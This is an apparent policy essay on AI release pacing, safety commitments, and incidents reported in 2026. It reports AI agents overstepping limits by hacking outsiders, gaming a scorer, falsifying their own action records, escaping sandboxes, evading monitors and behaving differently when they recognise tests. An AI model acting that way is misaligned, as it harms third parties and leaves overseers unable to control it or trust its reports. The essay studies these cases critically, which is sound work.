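In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes it as the third safety group the company has disbanded, after its teams for superalignment (controlling AI far more capable than people) and AGI readiness. The company was preparing to list its shares, and several people responsible for safety and ethics had left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that they included the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar.

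OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different dangers, but it is disputed whether they still form a team.

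The reported spreading of risk work among the engineers who build OpenAI's models is the weakest evidence of drift. It can make warnings easier to act on, and OpenAI slowed Astra after the change. But it also makes it harder to say who is responsible if a warning goes unheeded, which even insiders have found difficult. A former employee told Obsolete, in a 2025 article, that they "could never really tell what we had promised" on safety procedures, or whether the company had done it.

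### Can competition reward caution?

A rule that blocks a release until safeguards exist can direct commercial pressure toward safety work. Delays in building the safeguards also delay sales, so managers have a reason to give the people building them more staff and computing power. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its scaling policy. Claude Fable 5 is a recent example, since Anthropic could not sell a model of that class to the public until it had classifiers it was willing to rely on.

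The same incentive encourages a company to decide that its safeguards are good enough. It works only while managers believe they cannot change the requirements, because rewriting a requirement is usually easier than meeting it. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic replaced some of its old requirements with a public roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It says it will grade itself openly and try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. Missing a goal may be embarrassing, but it does not prevent a company from launching the product.

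In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a broader claim for competition, which he calls the race to the top. He means adopting responsible practices and using "market-like forces" to make rivals copy them, and he stresses that he does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a good practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has seen similar effects with customers and the press, and he adds that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them.

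Amodei admits that a company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The six-month wait to release the first Claude fits that description, but OpenAI did not do the same, which shows the limit of leading by example.

The companies' written policies show some sign of copying. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The British government had asked developers for such policies ahead of a summit in November, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. Looser rules can spread in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI made its requirements depend partly on rivals' behaviour, and Anthropic did the same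 ten months later. The race to the top should work best for practices that job candidates can see. Pressure from rivals is strongest on testing time, and few candidates know how many days a company spends testing a model.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, rejects the idea that companies should set their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay, he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he thinks this concern comes second to Amodei's commercial ambitions. His evidence is that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while Amodei, its chief executive, called for the industry to slow down.

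Karpf's main argument is that commercial pressure weakens good intentions, whatever Amodei feels, and that a company can revise its own proposals as soon as they get in its way. He applies this to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it, and that evaluators without government backing would either be outmatched or hope for a job at the company they were checking. He would rather see agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

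Karpf's complaint that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic is less persuasive. A rule that suits one company may still be a good rule, just as an argument for releasing models may be sound even though it suits OpenAI. But the revisions since 2023 support his point that a company can take back its promises. Anthropic comes close to agreeing, writing in its own policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. They still disagree about who should write the rules, because Karpf does not want the industry to do it.

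### Telling a safety strategy from a sales calendar

Delaying a release is evidence that a company puts safety first only if a company that cared only about sales would probably not have delayed. Suppose, using invented figures, that when a repair conflicts with a launch date, a safety-led company waits eight times out of ten and a sales-led company waits once. Someone who thought both equally likely should, after seeing the company wait, put the odds at eight to one that it is safety-led. But if the company has just been through a public scandal, a sales-led company might wait six times out of ten to avoid another, and the odds would be only four to three. For the same reason, the slowdown of August 2026, when the Hugging Face attack was widely reported, is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a similar delay in a quiet month would have been.

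Readers can apply the test to any developer by looking at four kinds of conduct.

| What to look for | Conduct that suggests safety leads | Conduct that suggests sales lead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company wait while a rival gains? | Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI slowed Astra in 2026 | OpenAI moved releases forward after DeepSeek's success in 2025 |
| Does it launch when the tests and repairs are done? | OpenAI kept GPT-4 for more than six months | OpenAI cut testing from months to days, according to the Financial Times |
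| Do its limits hold when a model reaches them? | OpenAI applied its Critical rule to Astra | Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before first using it |
| Does it publish evidence against itself? | OpenAI explained how it had overruled its testers on GPT-4o | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model |

AI companies have a poor record of resisting commercial pressure on launch dates, at least in 2025, when OpenAI openly responded to a rival and reportedly shortened its tests within the same few months. They have a better record of delaying releases, but the clearest cases are few and the delays were brief. Anthropic's delay in 2022 is the most convincing, because the company gave up a chance to be first without a scandal forcing it to wait. Companies have often kept to the limits in their current rules, but they have also changed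 those rules in ways that give them more freedom next time. They have published useful evidence against themselves, though mostly about faults that users or journalists had already noticed.

OpenAI cannot offer its history of steady releases as evidence that it would stop releasing models when it should, because a company with no interest in safety could have made most of the same releases. None of this proves that sales decide every launch.

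Altman has since made a promise that outsiders can check. On 3 September 2026, around the time of Astra's launch, he told Axios that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on (quoted in TNW's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*). Later that month, he told Fortune that the company should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). If he means this, OpenAI will sometimes hold back a finished model while a competitor sells something better, and it will explain which safety work is missing.

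The rewritten Preparedness Framework will provide another check, because anyone can compare its rules for a Critical model with those that applied to Astra and see whether OpenAI has allowed itself something the old rules would have prohibited.

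## When can errors not be found or corrected after release?

Even a company that always delays a release when it should must still find and correct its mistakes afterward. It can fail for four reasons: some copies of the model may be outside its control, customers may oppose withdrawing the model, the fault may not be visible, or the first serious failure may do so much damage that nobody can use what they learned from it.

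### Copies that nobody can recall

Because every copy of GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could undo the update that made the model flatter people in April 2025. A developer loses that ability once other people have copies of the weights, whether or not it meant to publish them.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta got some websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones on people's own machines. Stable Diffusion's weights also leaked, 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI already planned to publish them, so the leak only took away its chance to change its mind.

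Approving users gradually does little to keep a model's weights from leaking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approved user has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them. With 100 users, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and with 1,000 users it is 63%. After the first leak, the developer's remaining release stages no longer limit who can get the weights.

The loss of control matters most when someone finds a fault late. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the public image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 included links to images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that websites stop distributing models based on that version unless someone had added safeguards. But people had been downloading the model and building on it for more than a year, and removing it from websites would not delete the copies they had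 kept.

Neither leak led to a known disaster, and Meta deliberately published the weights of its next version that July. The models of those years could do little that was very dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November 2026, can do far more. If someone finds a serious fault in it next year, Moonshot can offer a better model, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep using it.

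### A model its users would not give up

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, to simplify the product rather than to fix a fault. Many users protested immediately. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others wrote of losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman agreed to restore it for paying subscribers, and he soon said that suddenly removing models people relied on was a mistake. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only about 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that was probably several hundred thousand people.

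The protest delayed the withdrawal of GPT-4o by six months. If the model had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have refused to bring it back, since no customer could make the company run it. Protest is therefore a much weaker obstacle than a leak, but it gets stronger the longer a model has been available. The April rollback returned people to a version they had been using a few days before, while in August they lost a model that had been available for fifteen months.

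Some faults also give people a reason to defend the model. Some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back had become attached to it, and that October OpenAI included emotional reliance on chatbots among the harms it added to its safety tests. A company that finds such a fault will hear from many customers who don't consider it a fault.

Withdrawal would be harder still if people could no longer do the work without the model. An employer that has replaced its staff with an AI system cannot quickly rehire them. Advance notice helps such customers when a developer plans to retire a model, but not when the developer must withdraw it in an emergency.

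### Faults that stay out of sight

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth says engineers normally make progress by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He thinks humanity will probably survive if this method can fix AI's faults, so he argues that people who want to prevent a disaster should study the cases where it fails. His argument is not evidence of how common those cases are.

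His simplest example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so it fails silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have as much trouble as before, and nobody fixes the problems because nobody sees them.

Wentworth believes that training on human ratings removes the faults that raters notice but leaves, and may encourage, the ones they overlook.

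Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 faults and raters can see half of them. Training removes 45 of the visible faults and none of the others. The model now has 55 faults, but raters can see only five of them. If they assume they still see half, they will estimate that ten remain.

GPT-4o's flattery partly fits this account. Users in OpenAI's trial had liked it, but it was crude enough for the public to notice quickly. A milder form might have lasted much longer.

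Testing can also fail because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines a person who asks a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. It works, so he shares the plans. Someone later realises how easily the design can be turned into a bomb, but by then the plans are as hard to recall as published model weights. The generator would have passed every test of it as a source of electricity.

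Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly while it slowly poisoned the public. A test would have had to run for decades, with very many people, to reveal the whole effect. But leaded petrol is at least as good an example of a warning that people ignored. People already knew that lead was poisonous, several workers who made the additive died in 1924, and some public health experts objected at the time. Only the size of the harm was hidden, and the industry went ahead anyway.

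Even a developer's own errors can stay hidden for a long time. A blog commentary on Anthropic's own assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that one of the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. Anthropic also missed an incident in its own test records. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 of them and disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a fourth case, from January, was found only in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Most of that search was automated, and Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records an initial scan picked out.

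If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the fault, because the model will pass them all. Its developer may then give it more freedom because of its good record.

### One chance to get it right

The argument that trial and error must eventually fail is most closely associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into the time before an AI system is able to overpower humanity and the time after. They argue that engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't reach for repairs once it is far from Earth.

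This argument holds even if AI improves slowly and the earlier tests were careful. However slow the progress, there will be a first system that could win a conflict with people. While a model is too weak to take control, nobody can observe what it would do if it could. At best, engineers can imitate that situation, and a capable model may recognise the imitation.

OpenAI has accepted part of this. It wrote in 2023 that people will be unable to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and so "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". A single-author essay that MIRI published in reply to OpenAI's 2025 post criticizes the post for leaving this out. The post instead gave an example of supervision that improves along with the models, in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in AI-written summaries. That research dates from June 2022, a year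 before the warning, so OpenAI evidently did not think it had solved the problem when it gave the warning. The idea may still work, but to rely on it, people have to trust the AI that writes the criticism.

Anthropic also relies on earlier models when it assesses new ones. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered fault that affects their behaviour everywhere. One of the four supporting claims is that experience with previous models makes such a fault unlikely. The company lists as a limit of its assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, experience with previous models becomes a poor guide at the point where Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to.

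### Do weaker models give warning?

Supporters of gradual release can reasonably reply that if capability grows in steps, a model able to take over the world will come after models that could do only part of what a takeover requires. Some of those earlier models will probably try to misbehave and fail, because weak models often have poor judgement. People will then see what kind of fault they have while it is still possible to switch them off. For a fault to go unnoticed until it is too late, a model would have to be cunning enough to hide it, and the less cunning models before it would have to show no sign of it.

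Current models already show some of these faults. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards and given it real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code.

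AISI then recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

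This strongly supports the reply. A model far too weak to overpower anyone showed a serious fault during a test of its hacking skills, and the testers learned from it. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. But the fault was a readiness to harm people on a flimsy excuse, which is related to a deliberate attempt to take control but different from it, and a remedy for one might not fix the other.

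The reply is also stronger if each model gives an independent chance of a warning. Suppose five models come before the dangerous one, and each has an even chance of revealing a certain fault. If those chances are independent, all five will fail to reveal it in only one case in 32. If the same factor determines the result for all five, perhaps because they all recognise the same kind of test, they will fail to reveal it in half of all cases. For a developer whose models have similar training and are given similar tests, the probability is probably between these two figures.

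People can also explain a warning away. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration was real, since Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access when it did. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better.

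### Can anyone read the warnings?

Developers increasingly rely on monitors to catch misbehaviour that training has not prevented. A monitor is often a second language model that reads the first model's actions, written reasoning, or both. In *Loss of Oversight*, published by AISI in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used interviews with 25 experts to assess how such methods might weaken. In a later AISI study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) measured what is happening and concluded that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are getting weaker, some faster than they had expected.

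One reason is that models now need to write down less of their reasoning, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can't check work the model does without writing it down. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that take such a student six minutes.

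AISI also told models to break out of simulated restrictions while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected setting, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. However, the newer model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but it has seen no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

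In 96% of the runs of one alignment evaluation, the same model considered whether it was being tested. It did not necessarily conclude each time that it was, or behave better as a result. The figure would also mean much less if the model wondered about this just as often in ordinary work. Anthropic's own figures are more relevant. Using tools that read a model's internal state, the company found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Readers therefore can't correct the test results for this effect.

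Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. A model that harms people because it believes they are simulated may also harm real people when it mistakes them for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, whether or not the model believed the situation was real. There is no similar rule for good behaviour. Later Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains it. Better training would mean that people had learned from a warning and corrected the fault, while greater awareness of testing would mean that the fault was still there and had become harder to see.

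Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in its August assessment, but an outside review should worry supporters of gradual release more than that rating does. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were still limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

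The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. If the review is right, most of the present safety comes from limits on the models' capabilities, and each new release reduces those limits. A developer could assess several models with the same methods, find a low risk each time, and be correct until the models became capable enough for the methods to matter.

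Warnings can also arrive late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had not concluded that they had. METR published the review almost four months after 15 July, and by then Anthropic had released a stronger model.

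Small steps make such thresholds easier to miss. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the tests of how much each Claude model helps experts with dangerous biology. The scores rise moderately with each model, and each time Anthropic decides whether the new score is high enough to matter. Mowshowitz agrees with the latest decision but doubts that this process would reveal a real jump in danger before it happened.

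### Sorting the risks

How much gradual release can reduce a risk depends on whether people notice the harm, whether they can stop it, and how much damage it does before they stop it.

| Risk | How well gradual release handles it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, obvious faults in a hosted model, such as flattery | Well | Users notice within days, and the developer can restore an earlier version |
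| Common misuse of a hosted model, such as spam | Well | The developer can see the requests and close accounts |
| Faults that users like or have come to depend on | Partly | The developer can withdraw the model, but it may hesitate, and customers lose something they need |
| Harm that takes years to appear | Partly | A small release exposes fewer people, but the developer may widen it before anyone sees the harm |
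| Misbehaviour by a model that often recognises tests | Partly | Failures still give warning, but good results are weak evidence |
| A serious fault in published or leaked weights | Not at all once the weights are out | The developer can't change or withdraw other people's copies |
| A catastrophic attack that succeeds the first time | Not at all | Cutting off the attacker afterwards saves nobody |
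| A model that conceals its aims until people can no longer stop it | Not at all | Its earlier good behaviour earns it more freedom |

A risk can move to a different row of the table even if the model stays the same. If a developer publishes the weights of a hosted model that helps criminals write spam, it can no longer stop them by closing their accounts. Keeping the model hosted and starting with a few users can make some errors easier to find or correct, as can designing tests that a model can't tell from ordinary work. These measures don't help with the risks in the last two rows. For those, the developer needs protection that works before the release, and it can't rely on the safety record of earlier models that couldn't do the same harm.

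## What if the most capable models are used only inside the company?

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to release can still let its staff use it to write the company's software, produce training data or do AI research. This can go on for months before a release, and the company may never release the model at all. Until it does, people outside the company know only its weaker models.

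Internal use weakens both claims for releasing in steps. If a company's staff work with a level-seven model while the public has level four, schools, courts and employers are adapting to a system three levels behind. The engineering claim holds up better, because employees find faults too, as they did with OpenAI's long-running model. But a company can find faults this way without releasing the model, and the model can harm outsiders before it is released. It can also speed up the company's research, so the next model arrives sooner.

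### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

The main evidence of a large gap between internal and public models is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report by Mills (24 November 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

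In their statements, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that there is a gap. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The company added that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

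Mills's sources are anonymous and don't quantify how far ahead the internal models are, but some published results support their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outsiders can't judge from these results how large the gap is in hacking or biology.

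In August the gap at Anthropic had seemed smaller. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that staff used heavily for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had brought earlier in the year. It had no plans to release Model 2, and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. Some gap is normal, since a developer always has something newer than its latest product. Anthropic had also told the public that Model 2 existed, which at least gave people a reason to prepare.

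### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Each agent was a copy of a model working on a task with tools, such as the ability to run code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills, and the model that drove the attack was a research model the company did not intend to release. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, also took part.

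The behaviour had begun earlier, in training. In May and June OpenAI's agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant many of them to work alone and offline. An internal team noticed both problems in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents' message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they decided the test under way did not need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service and crashed it. The leaders handling that failure did not know about the message board. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed testing.

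The agents set up a new board on 8 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later studied what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

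Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve because of errors in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but they thought an automated scorer would notice and fail them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

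Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and took part anyway, while others refused. Redwood described the behaviour as score-seeking, not as part of a longer-term scheme. But agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications. A company that judges its models by such records would need to know that they may contain falsifications.

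The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and access to the company's messaging system. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account on another service. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

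OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the following day.

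METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it covers little else. OpenAI chose the dates and left its earlier training problems and its own response out of the investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR wrote that, except where noted, the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. Outsiders have mainly OpenAI's own account of how the company missed the warnings.

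### Safeguards designed for customers

OpenAI already had protections that would probably have stopped the attack, but it used them mostly on the models it sold. It left them off this test to measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions, the agents' tendency to break into computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but was not running it on this test. The company found that the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

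OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its largest training runs and its employees' daily use of the models. It now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff who get one of the most severe alerts must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also isolated its test computers more strictly and began training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

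Gradual release could not have limited the damage to Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the research model to anyone. A developer that adds its strongest safeguards at release leaves the model less protected while staff are still discovering what it can do. This matters little for a weak model, but a model that can break out of a test needs its safeguards before the test begins. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta had separately reported similar escapes during internal testing.

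OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and published what it had learned. The incident supports part of the case for iterative deployment, since a real failure led to better safeguards while the damage was still limited. But the lesson came from a test, and an outside company that had not agreed to take part suffered much of the harm.

### When each model helps build the next

Internal use can also shorten the time between successive models. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a capable model can do some of each. Staff with a better model finish the next one sooner, and that model speeds up work on the one after it.

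Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company needs twelve months to build its second model, and that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The third model then takes eight months, the fourth 5.3, the fifth 3.6 and the sixth 2.4. The company has its sixth model after about 31 months, but if it releases its newest model once a year, the public has only the third by then. Even if the company released every model as soon as it was built, a legislature that needs six months to respond to each one would have enough time in the first two intervals but not in the later ones.

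Real research would probably not speed up as regularly as in this example. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, large training runs take time however good the code is, and the easiest improvements may come first. But a steady schedule of public releases can still hide an acceleration inside the company.

There is some evidence that AI research has begun to accelerate. In November, METR published an assessment of how far AI had automated research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, cites Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comparison of METR's findings with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought extremely fast. In that scenario, AI research reaches the same speed-up around March 2027. Jurkovic, who works at METR but wrote for himself, thinks superintelligence may arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. This forecast is based on one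 company's research and could be wrong by years. If it is roughly right, most institutions will have time for one more response at best.

### Slowing development instead of release

Delaying release does nothing to prevent accidents during testing or to slow research that speeds itself up. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a rule that blocks only dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. Westover adds that thieves could steal and misuse a company's research methods even if the company never built a dangerous model.

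In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic then disclosed a pause of several weeks in some of its training of unreleased models. This came after two incidents reported in July, including Mythos 5's misconduct in the British government's test. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions each company makes as it goes along.

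OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed in part. On 20 September an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, compared with about a week in July. But the system meant to stop the run automatically failed, and the model continued for another two and a half hours.

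OpenAI responded with a second, broader pause, which covered training, testing and any tool use by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). ChatGPT and the API kept running, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI decided to abandon the training run, even though it had already penalised such escapes, and start a new one with more alignment work. It warned that further pauses were possible.

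Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, observes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. A day before publishing Kahn's article, Fortune reported that OpenAI's rogue agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had written in August that the July events did not affect customer data, which was wrong if the leak was part of those events.

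Anthropic went further on 30 November, without a new incident to prompt it. In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced three measures:

1. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.
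2. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.
3. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The first two measures slow development, but the third by itself widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what the public has seen. During that pause, staff can keep using a new model, and after 14 days they can use it to build a better one.

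### Six weeks or two days?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures gain, using a computer model that simulates AI progress as AI takes over more of the research. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so the group reports the median. Lifland, who wrote up the results, found that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thought this estimate was slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to study how waiting periods would affect the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI).

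| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | AI can do nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
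| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | AI can do nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |

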